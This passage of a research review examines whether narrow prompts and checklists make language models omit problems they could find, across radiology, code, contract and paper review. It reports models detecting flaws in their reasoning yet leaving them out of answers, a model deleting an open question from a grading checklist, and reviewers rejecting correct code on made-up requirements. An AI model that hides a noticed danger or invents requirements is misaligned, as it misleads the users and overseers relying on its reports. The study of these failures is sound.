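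Shin concludes that the company behind a model matters more than its size, perhaps because companies weigh following instructions against reporting dangers differently in training. Size doesn't explain everything, since GPT-4o left out the finding as often as the much smaller GPT-4o mini. The company doesn't explain everything either, since Sonnet and Haiku, which also come from Anthropic, left out every dangerous finding under the exclusive instruction. Opus 4.8 was also newer than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so comparing one large model per company can't separate the effect of the company from the effect of the release date. The comparison is mainly useful as a counterexample, because it shows that at least one model kept reporting the danger under instructions that stopped the others from reporting it.

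### Were the models just obeying?

An obvious objection is that the user asked about the nodule and the model answered the question. On this view, Shin measured whether the model followed instructions, and comparing that to blindness is misleading.

Shin points out that the people who missed the gorilla were also following instructions. Shin argues that obedience makes the danger worse, because the more faithfully a model follows a badly chosen question, the more reliably it leaves out whatever the question didn't cover.

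The argument about danger is right, because a patient with a collapsed lung is no better off if the model left it out to follow instructions. But the reason for the omission affects what the experiment is evidence for. If the models left the finding out because they took the request literally, they can still find problems, and the person writing the prompt can fix the omission by asking a better question. If the narrow task made the models less likely to detect the finding at all, a better question might not be enough. Shin treats these cases alike in the reply, and the results don't distinguish them.

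The objection is strongest for the exclusive instruction, because a model that obeyed it perfectly would have a report rate of 0%. The result is mainly a good reason never to put such an instruction in a medical prompt. The rib-counting task provides almost equally weak evidence. It doesn't forbid mentioning the star, but someone who asks for a number and gets one has little reason to complain.

The responses to the work-up request are the study's best evidence that an ordinary request can keep a model from reporting something its user would want to know, because the request didn't tell the models to leave anything out. A radiologist who carefully assessed a nodule but didn't mention a tension pneumothorax on the same scan would struggle to defend the omission by citing the wording of the question. The models' behaviour also varied too much for the request to have one obvious literal meaning.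 Opus nearly always mentioned the danger, Haiku and Sonnet did so about half the time, and GPT-4o rarely did. Under the exclusive instruction, Haiku and Sonnet never mentioned it. If the work-up request had simply meant "only the nodule", the two instructions should have given the same result.

One version of the objection still applies here, because the user supplied the text that contained the dangerous finding. It might be reasonable to assume that the user has read the description, is dealing with the tension pneumothorax, and now wants help with the nodule. That assumption would be wrong for most reviews of contracts or code, where people ask for a review because they don't know what the problems are. The image experiment avoids this difficulty because nobody had described the star in words, but the star was harmless and the open prompt contained a hint.

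Shin points to a related result by Yan and colleagues (2025), who gave image models flawed requests, such as a question about an object that wasn't in the picture. The models often went along with the request, although more explicit prompts showed that they could spot the problem. Pointing out the flaw would have helped the user get what they asked for, so the models' failure to mention it is harder to justify as a literal reading of a sensible instruction. It suggests that a habit of compliance can hide problems even when complying doesn't help the user.

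Two fairly easy experiments would help. Doctors could read the same work-up request and say what they would expect a colleague to mention, which would show whether the omission counts as a mistake. Shin could also add a sentence to the prompt asking for anything else that looks dangerous, as in the "checklist plus" prompt. The closest Shin came was having a second model check the first one's report for omissions, which changes the reviewer as well as the question.

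Experiments with one target can't settle whether a checklist narrows what a model finds by less or more than Shin's figures. The narrowing could be smaller because a list of twenty rules is a clearer sign that the user cares about the whole document, makes the model look at more of it, and gives the answer more places where an extra problem could fit. It could be larger because a detailed list can look complete in a way that a request about one nodule hardly does, and a model might take the absence of a rule as a sign that the user doesn't care about that kind of problem.

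### MixRea and the limits of multiple choice

*MixRea* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the gorilla, but it tests whether a model takes account of both "explicit" and "implicit" information. The benchmark has 2,246 multiple-choice questions about short stories. The explicit information is a hypothetical condition in the question, and the implicit information is a detail in the story that also affects the answer. Suppose a story about a woman planning a holiday mentions in passing that she has very little money, and the question asks what would happen if she were afraid of flying. In a good answer, she takes the train and sleeps on a friend's sofa, which fits both facts.

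Cai and colleagues built these questions from an older collection in which several questions about one story share the same four possible answers. They took two questions with different answers, kept one as the explicit question, and had GPT-4o work the content of the other into the story. Each option then combines two events:

| Option | Fits the question? | Fits the detail in the story? |
|---|---|---|
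| A (correct) | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no, contradicts it |
| C | no | yes |
| D | yes | no, unrelated to it |

The benchmark shuffles the order of the options. A model that answers the question but ignores the detail should tend to choose D, so the design can distinguish some kinds of mistake from others.

The 21 models scored between 27% and 68%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro highest; guessing would give 25%. Gemini's answers matched the explicit information 91.4% of the time and the implicit information 76.5% of the time, and every other model also did better on the explicit information. The models ignored the implicit detail in about 9% to 20% of their answers, and Gemini did so in 9.4%. Judging by its scores, another 14% of Gemini's answers contradicted the detail and 9% got the explicit information wrong. Fewer than a third of its mistakes therefore came from ignoring the detail, the kind of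 mistake most like missing a gorilla.

The paper's headline figure, the share of stories for which Gemini answered every question correctly, is lower, at 42.8%. Cai and colleagues take the gap between this score and ordinary accuracy as a sign that the models' reasoning is unstable. Much of the gap arises because each story has several questions, 3.34 on average, and the model must answer all of them correctly. A model with an independent 68% chance on each question would get three out of three right only 31% of the time. Gemini's score is higher than that, so its mistakes seem to cluster in particular stories, as one would expect if some stories are just harder.

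More basically, MixRea is weak evidence of narrowing because it has no open prompt. Without one, we can't tell whether a model that missed the lack of money would have mentioned it when asked what matters in the story. The instruction also isn't really narrow, since the model must analyse the story and choose the option that fits both the question and the story, which makes using the detail part of the task.

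In another comparison in the paper, the models' accuracy was fairly high when they had to use only the explicit information or only the implicit information. It fell when they had to combine two pieces of information, even when both were stated openly, and it fell further when one was implicit. Cai and colleagues describe all of this as inattentional blindness, but the drop with two openly stated facts looks more like ordinary difficulty in combining them. Only the additional drop could reflect a failure to notice the implicit fact, and it could also come from the extra inference that an implicit fact requires.

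Cai and colleagues read the models' explanations for their wrong answers and found that the main cause was focusing on the question and neglecting differences between the options. But the prompt asked for the answer before the explanation, so an explanation may only justify a choice the model had already made. Their remedy, having the model generate questions about each sentence of the story before answering, raised accuracy by 0.9 to 5.3 points. If unnoticed details were the main obstacle, going through the story sentence by sentence might have helped more, but the technique may simply be a poor one.

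The multiple-choice format could itself lower accuracy. In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked image models open questions, kept those the models answered correctly, and asked for the same information again as yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Three families of models each lost more than 15% of their correct answers on one standard set of images. Some of that loss may be selection error, because the questions were chosen by a single successful run. A question counted as lost if the model failed either of the two new versions. MixRea has no images, so the size of the effect there could be quite different. A wrong choice among four options also differs from leaving a problem out of a written review.

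### What newer models do

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of Shin's experiments, or a repeat with models released since June 2026. This matters because models change quickly. *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* (Couch, 2026) tracks scores on a test in which a graph contradicts what the model would expect, such as fir trees whose trunks stop getting thicker as they grow taller. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Shin also tested and which had the top score in MixRea, scored 9%. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scored 73%. The test measures how well models read a graph, not whether they volunteer a problem nobody asked about, but the improvement is a good reason not to assume that a 2025 model's omissions are still typical.

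A harder version of the test comes closer to Shin's question. Posit (2026), a company that makes data analysis software, had AI agents work through an ordinary-looking analysis and then asked them to plot data that had a subtle flaw. For example, a faulty sensor might have repeated the same reading, or someone might have filled in missing values so that they lay exactly on a line. The agent earned a full point for mentioning the flaw unprompted, and half a point for mentioning it only after a follow-up such as "what do you see in the plot?". The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 16%.

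Posit thinks the scores were low mostly because the models couldn't see the flaws, rather than because of severe narrowing. When the team made the flaws somewhat more obvious, the models mentioned them consistently. The combined score also doesn't show how many more flaws the models mentioned when asked. A score of 16% could mean that a model mentioned 16% of the flaws unprompted and found no more when asked, or that it mentioned none unprompted and 32% when asked. Only the second case would involve a reporting gap. Publishing the two rates separately would make this a useful test of narrowing in recent models, with realistic problems in place of pasted stars.

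Newer models also leave things out when the request is as broad as possible. Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *CLIMB*, created simulated patients with one to four medical conditions and asked six models for all the diagnoses that the evidence supported. When given the complete record at the start, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 named exactly the right set of conditions for 11% of the patients from one data source and 21% from the other. In the first group, it succeeded for 30% of the patients with one condition and none of those with four. This score also counts wrong extra diagnoses as failures, so it doesn't measure omissions alone, but the number of correct diagnoses rose much more slowly than the number of conditions. A simple statistical model recovered at least 79% of the sets in the first group, so the records contained the necessary information.

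When the models had to interview the patient instead, they tended to settle on the diagnosis that the opening symptoms suggested and keep asking about it. Making GPT-5.6 ask more questions mostly added wrong diagnoses. Kesmen and colleagues compare this to satisfaction of search in doctors. The models had not been told to focus on one condition.

Shin's models scored near-perfectly under the open prompt, but the radiology descriptions stated the dangerous finding, so a model only had to repeat it. These results show that a model can miss a great deal even under an open prompt when it has to work out the problem from scattered evidence. The reporting gap between open and narrow prompts may then be smaller because the model already reports fewer problems under the open one.

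*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that every leading programming agent in its tests copied security flaws from existing code into new code. When the agents later reviewed their own work, they identified the flaws in 69.9% of reviews on average, so they could often recognise a problem they hadn't avoided while writing the code. In 76.5% of cases they attributed the unsafe choice to following the existing code, although an agent's account of its own reasons may not be accurate. The experiment doesn't show whether the agents had noticed the flaws while writing, or whether they would have mentioned them if the original request had asked about security.

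## Experiments that add rules, rubrics or checklists

Most people who write review rules write several, but almost nobody has published a test of how such a list affects the unlisted problems a model reports. Across code review, vulnerability detection and the grading of other models' work, only one experiment seems to score unlisted problems under a checklist of many items, and it doesn't compare those results with an open prompt's. The other experiments score only listed problems, or count listed and unlisted problems together.

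### A checklist with and without an open question

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies checklists for grading security reports. An AI agent inspects a company's cloud accounts and writes a short report on their weaknesses, such as payroll files that anyone on the internet can open. To grade the report, a model judge compares it with a full inventory of the accounts and answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The report passes only if every answer is yes. The researchers invented twelve companies for the study, so they knew what each report should contain.

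The hand-written checklist had six questions per company, based on the planted weaknesses. The researchers then added one more real weakness to each inventory, so a previously correct report now left out something important. These twelve reports test whether a checklist can catch an omission its author didn't anticipate.

A model wrote the second checklist, then revised it after seeing 36 reports marked pass or fail. Some reports had failed for omissions that no question covered, and the model added an open question asking whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. Finally, the researchers had models review both checklists four times for gaps and ambiguities. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge and Claude Opus 5.5 revising the checklists, the results were as follows.

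| Checklist | Correct reports passed | Planted flaws caught | Unplanned omissions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 35 of 36 | 60 of 60 | 0 of 12 |
| Hand-written, after model revision | 2 of 36 | 60 of 60 | 11 of 12 |
| With an open question | 30 of 36 | 60 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| With an open question, after model revision | 29 of 36 | 60 of 60 | 1 of 12 |

The zero in the first row is less impressive than it looks because the judge could only answer the six questions, so it could not report any other problem even if it had spotted one. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports the same limitation in a live ordering agent, whose judge often used free text to note defects that its rubric had no category for.

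We also don't know how an open prompt would have done on those twelve reports. Asgari and colleagues give open-prompt results only for a smaller set, in which twelve other reports left out a planted weakness. When the prompt asked only whether each report was correct, Sonnet passed all twelve, Haiku passed ten and Opus passed nine. The hand-written checklist caught all twelve. The checklist clearly helped with omissions it listed, and it may not have made unlisted ones harder to find, because the open prompt might have missed those too. However, that prompt never mentioned completeness, and one that asked what was missing could do much better.

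The experiment is more useful as a comparison between a closed list and a list with an open question, the "checklist" and "checklist plus" arms of the four-arm test. The two checklists also differed in other ways, but the revisions come close to isolating the effect of the open question. Opus deleted the question for nearly every company, calling it vague in one note, and the catches fell from twelve to three in one series of revisions and to one in the other. Sonnet kept the question but turned it into a list of the items it expected, and the catches fell to three. Haiku sometimes wrote the expected answer into the question, and the catches fell to eight. The revised checklists still caught everything else the original had caught.

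The open question also doesn't seem to have caused any wrong failures. The checklist that contained it wrongly failed six correct reports, but all six failures came from questions left over from the model's first draft. Adding requirements that the task never mentioned was a much worse way to catch unlisted problems. Opus had done this in the checklist in the second row of the table, requiring, for example, advice on how to fix each weakness, and that checklist failed almost everything.

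This evidence comes from twelve invented companies and one family of models. Still, anyone who asks a model to tidy up a set of review rules should check that it has kept the open-ended question.

### Forty searches for forty flaws

Smart contracts are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, and they are hard to fix after release. *LLM-SmartAudit* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that reviews them in two ways. In the broad mode, several copies of a model discuss the contract and report any vulnerability they find. In the targeted mode, they work through 40 scenarios, each with advice and examples for detecting one known type of vulnerability. The researchers ran both modes on contracts in which human auditors had found 1,408 serious flaws.

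| Flaws in real contracts | Broad mode found | Targeted mode found |
|---|---|---|
| 304 of standard types | 92 (30%) | 147 (48%) |
| 1,104 with complex logic | 110 (10%) | 525 (48%) |

The targeted mode gained most on the complex flaws. These depend on what a particular contract is meant to do, so a fixed list might leave many of them out. If most of them lay outside the 40 scenarios, the result would be strong evidence against narrowing, but Wei and colleagues did not score the flaws inside and outside the scenarios separately.

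The targeted mode also had about forty chances to find each flaw. Each scenario is a separate, narrow task, so the system is more like forty specialists than one reviewer with a long list. Even if each specialist reported only its own type of flaw, the combined report could cover many types. The researchers don't say how many false alarms there were on the real contracts, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain users would see in practice.

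A smaller test, with ten vulnerable and ten safe contracts for each of ten standard types of flaw, did count false alarms. GPT-4o found 88 of the 100 flaws in the broad mode and 98 in the targeted mode, with one false alarm in each. The whole gain came from two types. For one of them, flaws that let an attacker profit from the order of transactions, the number found rose from three to ten. The broad mode did as well as the targeted mode on the other eight types.

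*Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis* (2024) reports a similar result for ordinary software. Averaged across models and types of weakness, instructions written for a specific type led to higher accuracy than either a basic prompt or a general request to reason step by step. Each task named one type of weakness, and the accuracy scores covered only that type.

A prompt might also lead a model to apply a checklist that nobody supplied. *GLM-5.2's Code Reviews Are Only as Good as Your Prompt* describes a test in which Kilo, which makes a coding assistant, planted ten subtle bugs in a task-management program and asked the model GLM-5.2 to review it. Telling the model to review the code as if it were approving or blocking a release led it to report weak password hashing, missing rate limits and other standard security concerns. These were real problems, but the model found slightly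 fewer of the planted bugs than after a casual request. The number found ranged from four to seven across runs, and Kilo apparently ran each combination of settings once, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The bugs that GLM-5.2 kept missing involved several parts of the program, such as archived tasks still appearing in search results and exports. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found a related pattern when models judged the work of research agents. Judging one step or passage at a time worked better for local errors, while judging the whole piece worked better for failures such as drifting off topic. Neither study varied a checklist, but the results suggest that a future test could include unlisted problems that span several parts of a document. A checklist whose items each concern one place could plausibly distract a model from problems that appear only when it compares several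 places.

### Lists of what a document should contain

The clearest evidence for supplying a list comes from medical publishing. PRISMA 2020 is a checklist of what to report in a systematic review, a study that collects and combines earlier research. In *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking*, Kataoka, So and colleagues (2025) had ten models judge whether ten published reviews had reported each item. The models agreed with human experts on about 79% of items when the prompt included the checklist, and on 45% when it didn't. The format of the checklist made no significant difference.

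The study's "sensitivity" is the share of properly reported items that a model recognised as reported. Its "specificity" is the share of items left out of a review that a model identified as missing, so it measures the recall of problems. With the checklist, the models found about 67% of the missing items, compared with 31% without it. They wrongly marked 12% to 14% of the reported items as missing with the checklist, and 45% without it.

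The checklist improved recall and reduced false findings, but the condition without it was not an open prompt. If a model guessed at random, the percentage of reported items it recognised and the percentage of missing items it recognised would add up to 100%, for example 60% and 40%. Without the checklist, they added up to only 87%, probably because the models often didn't know which items they had to judge, or left some out. Much of the gain may therefore come from telling the models which items to judge. The study also scored only PRISMA items, so a model would have received no credit for spotting that a review had used the wrong statistical test.

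Models can miss a problem even when it is on the checklist. GPT-5 found 86% of the missing items with the checklist, but GPT-4o found only 34%. Kataoka and colleagues then ran another model, Qwen3-Max, on 120 reviews, and it found 49%. For 14 items, it missed every absence. One of these items was the method used to tabulate or display results, which Qwen3-Max marked as reported in all 92 reviews that had left it out.

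*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tests how well language models detect omissions in clinical notes written by AI. Judges that gave the whole note a single score reached at most 0.634. Judges given a generated checklist of about 25 items did little better, at 0.647. Judges that gave a separate fixed-choice verdict on each of about 62 facts reached 0.817. When the researchers gave a judge a list of facts but still asked for a single score, its result rose only from 0.570 to 0.634. They attribute about a third of the improvement to having the list and the rest to having to answer every item.

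That is a good argument for making a model go through a list item by item, at least when the list can be nearly complete. A doctor's conversation with a patient contains a limited number of facts, so someone can list most of them. Listing everything that could be wrong with a contract or a computer program is much harder.

### Asking a reviewer to check the numbers

Reviewing a scientific paper is closer to an open-ended task. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to a machine learning conference and asked two models to review them. With an ordinary review prompt, the models detected 12.1% of the errors. They detected 22.2% when the prompt also instructed them to check the numbers in the abstract against the results, compare claims about figures with the images, and confirm that references to figures and tables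 matched their content.

The models still wrote a full review, so this setup resembles the "checklist plus" arm more than a closed list. Among the inserted errors, the list covered changed numbers and misdescribed figures but mostly left out reversed conclusions, overstated claims and invalid statistical statements. Checking the abstract against the results could still reveal some of these.

Alharbi reports detection by type of error only for the ordinary prompt, so the experiment does not directly test narrowing. The total can rise even if a model finds fewer of the unlisted errors. Suppose half of the errors were listed. If detection of those rose from 9% to 39% while detection of unlisted errors fell from 15% to 5%, the total would still rise from 12% to 22%. A large fall was possible for at least one type of error, because under the ordinary prompt one of the models, Pixtral-Large, detected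 about 70% of the invalid statistical statements, its best result for any type. Alharbi has released the test materials, so repeating the comparison with separate scores for each type would be fairly easy.

The study also doesn't count the baseless complaints each prompt produced, so the prompts' precision is unknown. Both models were weak by current standards. Even with the extra instruction, they missed 78% of the errors, and neither detected any reversed trends under the ordinary prompt.

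### Guidelines for scoring papers and answers

Several experiments test whether guidance brings a model's *scores* closer to people's. Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, had three models rate 1,500 conference papers from 1 to 10. They compared no guidance, official reviewer guidelines from several conferences, and guidelines that another model had extracted from human reviews. They also turned the extracted guidelines into a rubric that added a point for each merit, subtracted one for each fault and rescaled the total. The table shows the typical distance from the average human rating (the root mean squared error), so lower is better.

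| Guidance | Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06 | 3.86 | 3.58 |
| NeurIPS guidelines, original text | 2.07 | 2.72 | 2.51 |
| NeurIPS guidelines, as bulleted instructions | 3.08 | 3.18 | 3.32 |
| Guidelines extracted from good reviews | 3.22 | 3.13 | 3.48 |
| The same, as a point-scoring rubric | 4.42 | 4.26 | 4.57 |

Official guidelines lowered the error in eight of nine comparisons, while the rubric raised it every time. This may be partly because a rubric of this kind gives a fatal flaw the same weight as a minor one. As the middle row shows, rewriting the NeurIPS guidelines as bullet points removed all of their benefit for Qwen3-30B-A3B, about three quarters of it for Qwen3-32B and about 40% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The ACL Rolling Review guidelines, however, worked slightly better as bullet points.

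None of these results measure which problems the models found. Models tend to rate papers too generously. In Alharbi's study, average model ratings stayed between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group of papers, while human reviewers gave the clear rejects 3.4. A guideline could therefore bring a model's ratings closer to human ratings just by making it harsher about everything, without helping it find more flaws.

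In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) asked whether model judges need a checklist for every answer. They had eight models judge answers with no checklist, with a checklist every time, or with one only when ten repeated judgements disagreed. They also tried six ways of writing the checklists, giving 48 combinations of model and method.

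When the judges chose the better of two answers, using checklists selectively brought a statistically significant improvement in 20 of the 48 combinations. Six of the eight models did worst with no checklist. When the judges scored a single answer from 1 to 5, none of the 48 combinations improved significantly. Human raters agreed only moderately on the scores in that task, so there was a less clear standard for a checklist to bring the models closer to.

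Furuhashi and colleagues did not score unlisted problems either, but they found that many checklist items with little relation to the human scores still overlapped with criteria that people had written. An item can therefore be sensible to check even if it has little to do with which answers people prefer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, reports that rubrics improve judges' accuracy on standard examples and reduce it on adversarial ones. That would fit narrowing if the adversarial answers met the listed criteria and failed in some other way, but the survey's statement is too general to establish this.

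### More demands and more false alarms

A list can also interfere with the rest of the job. *SWE-Gate*, by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), gives AI agents 303 programming tasks, each with a bug to fix and an extra requirement based on a real code reviewer's comment. For example, an error message might have to name the unsupported data type. The agents saw the bug description in both conditions of the experiment, but the extra requirement in only one.

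With the requirement stated, the number of repairs across four models that fixed the bug and met the requirement rose from 360 to 423, but the number that fixed the bug at all fell from 706 to 644. GPT-5.5's rate of fixing the bug fell only from 75.6% to 74.9%, while GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 71.6% to 61.7%. He et al. suggest that the added requirement made the repairs more complex and steered agents away from simpler ones that would have worked. Each model had only one attempt per task in each condition, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

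One extra rule made some models worse at something the prompt had explicitly asked for. This isn't narrowing, because the prompt described the bug in both conditions, but checklists could have the same effect. The effect might be larger for problems that the prompt doesn't mention.

The effect on false findings is better documented. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* had five models judge whether programs met their requirements. One prompt asked for a yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a fix. On one standard set of problems, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs with the first prompt, 59% with the second and 73% with the third. The share of faulty programs it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero. Other models changed less, and Mistral-Small rejected fewer correct programs when it was asked for an explanation.

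In about 14% of the mistaken rejections, the model relied on a requirement it had made up. In nearly half, it claimed broadly that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an example of a failure. These prompts contained no list of things to check, so the study provides no evidence about unlisted problems. Its figures may also overstate the effect. Farrag's similar comparison found an increase of only 2.2 points after correcting the answer key, though it used a different design and different programs.

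Asgari and colleagues varied the number of listed checks. They used a public collection of AI answers in which human annotators had marked the claims that the source material didn't support. The judges either gave an open verdict or applied three, six or ten general checks, and an answer failed if it failed any check. The last column shows *d′*, calculated from their results.

| Instruction | Unfaithful answers caught | Faithful answers wrongly failed | *d′* |
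|---|---|---|---|
| Open verdict | 88% | 19% | 2.04 |
| 3 checks | 93% | 23% | 2.19 |
| 6 checks | 96% | 44% | 1.92 |
| 10 checks | 95% | 59% | 1.42 |

Three checks were, if anything, slightly better than none. Ten caught few extra bad answers and failed most of the good ones. Much of this is because errors accumulate across checks. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of good answers, and the mistakes are independent, only about 60% of good answers (0.95¹⁰) pass all ten. The rule for combining the checks also matters. When the judge read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave an overall verdict, it passed 75% of the faithful answers instead of 41%. The trade-off was milder in a second collection, of conversation summaries, where ten checks raised the share of bad summaries caught from 76% to 84% and the share of good ones wrongly failed from 9% to 23%.

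### Why agreement between judges is not enough

Despite these costs, checklists became common in grading. Lee and colleagues introduced an influential early example, CheckEval, in 2024. As Furuhashi and colleagues describe it, CheckEval breaks a broad quality such as fluency into yes-or-no questions and scores a text by the share of yes answers. The main attraction was better agreement between judges. Two judges who rate fluency from 1 to 5 may disagree about what deserves a 4, but they are less likely to disagree about whether a sentence is missing a verb.

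This benefit was large for the security reports. When a report had to score 5 out of 5 on three general qualities, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. With the hand-written checklist, each model passed between 95.8% and 100% of them. People who want every judge to give the same grade therefore have a good reason to use a checklist.

But the three judges also agreed about the unplanned omissions. With the hand-written checklist, each of them missed all twelve, and with the open question they caught eleven, twelve and twelve. Agreement was high in both cases, so no one could have used it to tell which checklist made the judges miss the omissions. Recall of the listed problems wouldn't have helped either, since Sonnet caught all 60 planted flaws with either checklist. Shin's narrow tasks had the same problem, as the quality of a nodule work-up didn't show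 whether the model had left out a collapsed lung.

Low agreement isn't a reliable sign that a review is broad, either. Two reviewers with an open prompt may disagree because each found a different real problem, or because each made a different baseless complaint. For example, if one reviewer of the school notice reports the sandwiches and another reports the locked gates, their reports don't overlap, but parents would want to know about both problems.

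## Why models leave problems out

Suppose a model reviews the school notice with a checklist and doesn't mention the locked gates. It may not have compared the coach's return time with the time the caretaker locks up. It may have identified the clash but left it out of the answer, or it may have interpreted the request as covering only the sums and dates. These explanations lead to different predictions, even though the answer looks the same in each case.

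| Explanation | What the model's reasoning should contain | What should bring the problem back |
|---|---|---|
| Never examined | No comparison of the two times | Anything that makes the model look, such as a question about timings |
| Noticed but not reported | The clash, which then disappears from the answer | A suitable place in the answer to put it |
| Judged out of scope | Perhaps a remark that the user didn't ask about timings | A wider request, such as "and anything else that is wrong" |

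The explanations overlap. A model can decide that timings are out of scope before checking them, or it can find a clash and then leave it out because it decides timings are out of scope. A wider request changes what the model should report and also gives it a reason to look again, so if a better prompt leads the model to report a missing problem, that doesn't prove it had noticed the problem the first time.

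Shin nevertheless concludes that the models detected the dangerous findings but left them out, because they reported those findings under the open prompt. This is more plausible for the written descriptions, which state the danger plainly, than for the images, where a model counting ribs may never have detected the yellow star.

### Short answers and narrow answers

In one experiment, Shin tried to find what triggers the omissions. Shin used 24 of the radiology descriptions with a neutral request for a report, and added zero, one, two or three questions about the nodule. Adding a single question cut reporting of the dangerous finding from 100% to nearly zero. The answers also became much shorter.

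As the number of questions rose from one to two to three, the average answer grew from 189 characters to 435 to 1,046, and the Anthropic models began to mention the danger again, sometimes as an explicit alert. With three questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned it 88% of the time, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never did with any number of questions.

Shin favors *output scope* as the explanation, meaning the breadth of what the model commits to reporting. A single narrow question leads to a narrow answer, which has no natural place to mention a collapsed lung. But each added question made the answer both longer and broader, and no condition changed one without the other, so Shin accepts that the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

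Length can't fully explain the omissions, because "tension pneumothorax" is only 20 characters and would have fitted into even the shortest answers. The two OpenAI models also kept leaving the danger out as the number of questions grew, and in the main experiment GPT-4o usually wrote a complete nodule work-up without mentioning it. The scope explanation also has a problem, since a third question about the nodule doesn't make a collapsed lung more relevant. Perhaps several questions together look more like a request for a full report.

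An experimenter could separate the effects of scope and answer length by asking for all significant findings in under 200 characters, and by asking one narrow question that requires a 1,000-character answer. If the short open answers still mentioned the danger and the long narrow ones didn't, scope would be the better explanation. The judges should also read whole answers. Reading only the beginnings can't explain the sharp drop after one question, when answers were very short, but it could have hidden some late mentions in the longer ones.

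Claude Opus 4.8 reported the danger while acknowledging that the user had asked only about the nodule, which is the best sign that models represent scope at all. GPT-5's omissions are harder to interpret because Shin scored only the answers. GPT-5 reasons before it answers, so it could have noticed the danger while reasoning and then left it out. Shin instead takes the omissions as evidence that reasoning doesn't widen a model's view of the task.

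### Flaws that appear in the reasoning but not the answer

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models' reasoning with their answers. The researchers paired 654 images with requests that sounded sensible but had a flaw. The request might mention an object that wasn't there, fit several objects equally well, rely on a web page that contradicted itself, or ask for something impossible. One asked the model to put away "the computer" from a desk with several computers on it. GPT-4o dealt with the flaw in 35% of its answers and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in 31%. When the researchers asked a direct yes-or-no question about the flaw, GPT-4o was right 65% of the time and o3 83%.

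The yes-or-no scores need careful interpretation because every request was flawed, so all items of a given type had the same right answer. The small model Qwen2.5-VL seems to have answered "no" to at least three quarters of the questions of every type. It therefore scored 96% on missing objects, where "no" was right, and 3% on contradictions, where "no" was wrong. A tendency to give the same answer can't explain o3's results, because o3 scored at least 75% both where the right answer was "yes" and where it was "no". GPT-4o recognised only 29% of the contradictions even when asked directly, so it may often have failed to detect them.

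The researchers then told the models to write their reasoning in one marked section and their final answer in another, and a model judge scored each section separately. GPT-4o identified the flaw in 40.9% of its reasoning sections but only 17.7% of its answers. The gap for o3 was 14.5 percentage points, nearly all of it from the contradictory web pages. Four smaller open models had almost no gap. When their answers didn't mention a flaw, their reasoning usually didn't either.

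Yan and colleagues think the stronger models suppressed flaws they had detected because their training favours compliance. The format may also have contributed. Without separate sections for reasoning and answer, GPT-4o's answers dealt with the flaw 35% of the time, close to the 40.9% in its reasoning when the two were separated. So separating them may mostly have moved warnings from the answer to the reasoning. After writing down a concern, a model might use the answer section only for what the user requested. Someone who reads both sections would still see the warning, but a program that extracts only the answer would lose it.

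The models raised many of the flaws they had otherwise left out when they could ask clarifying questions. When GPT-4o could choose between asking a question and answering, it asked in 52% of cases, and its overall success rate rose from 35% to 58%. When the models had to ask a question, 96% of GPT-4o's questions and 95% of o3's addressed the hidden flaw.

An instruction to ask a clarifying question implies that something is unclear, though, so it gives the model a hint. The test also included no sound requests, so it couldn't measure how often a forced question raises a problem that doesn't exist. The result when o3 could choose whether to ask may be more informative. It asked a question in only 14% of cases, and its success rate rose only from 31% to 33%, so a lack of permission was evidently not the problem. Either o3 hadn't detected most of the flaws until it had to find something to ask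 about, or it had detected them but didn't rate them as worth a question.

### Four ways to miss an impossible problem

More recent models can also notice a flaw without acting on it. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid problem and a version made physically impossible by changing a value or assumption. The prompt didn't warn of flaws, and every reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

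In one problem, a loaded beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads would lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm, but the impossible version of the problem gives a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward. Two language models sorted the missed flaws into four categories without knowing which model had written each reply.

| Category | What the reply does | Example with the beam |
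|---|---|---|
| Noted | States the contradiction but still reports "solved" | Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out that the reading was inconsistent, ignored it and solved the rest |
| Misjudged | Makes a check that should reveal the flaw, but draws the wrong conclusion | Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the end had stayed down |
| Adopted | Uses the false value as given | Claude Haiku 4.5 built its answer on the reading |
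| Silent | Never uses or mentions the false value | A reply that solved the beam without referring to the gauge |

The coders applied the last two categories inconsistently, so Yang and Wang merged them into "unexamined" for their main results. No human expert checked the labels.

Three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together missed 12 of 90 flaws, and all 12 replies belonged in the "noted" category. In 11 of them, the model solved a corrected problem and reported the original as solved. Five of those 11 mentioned the correction only in the prose, outside the structured part of the reply. An engineer who read the whole reply would see the correction, but software that read only the status would miss it. A review system can similarly lose a real problem when a model files it under the wrong category.

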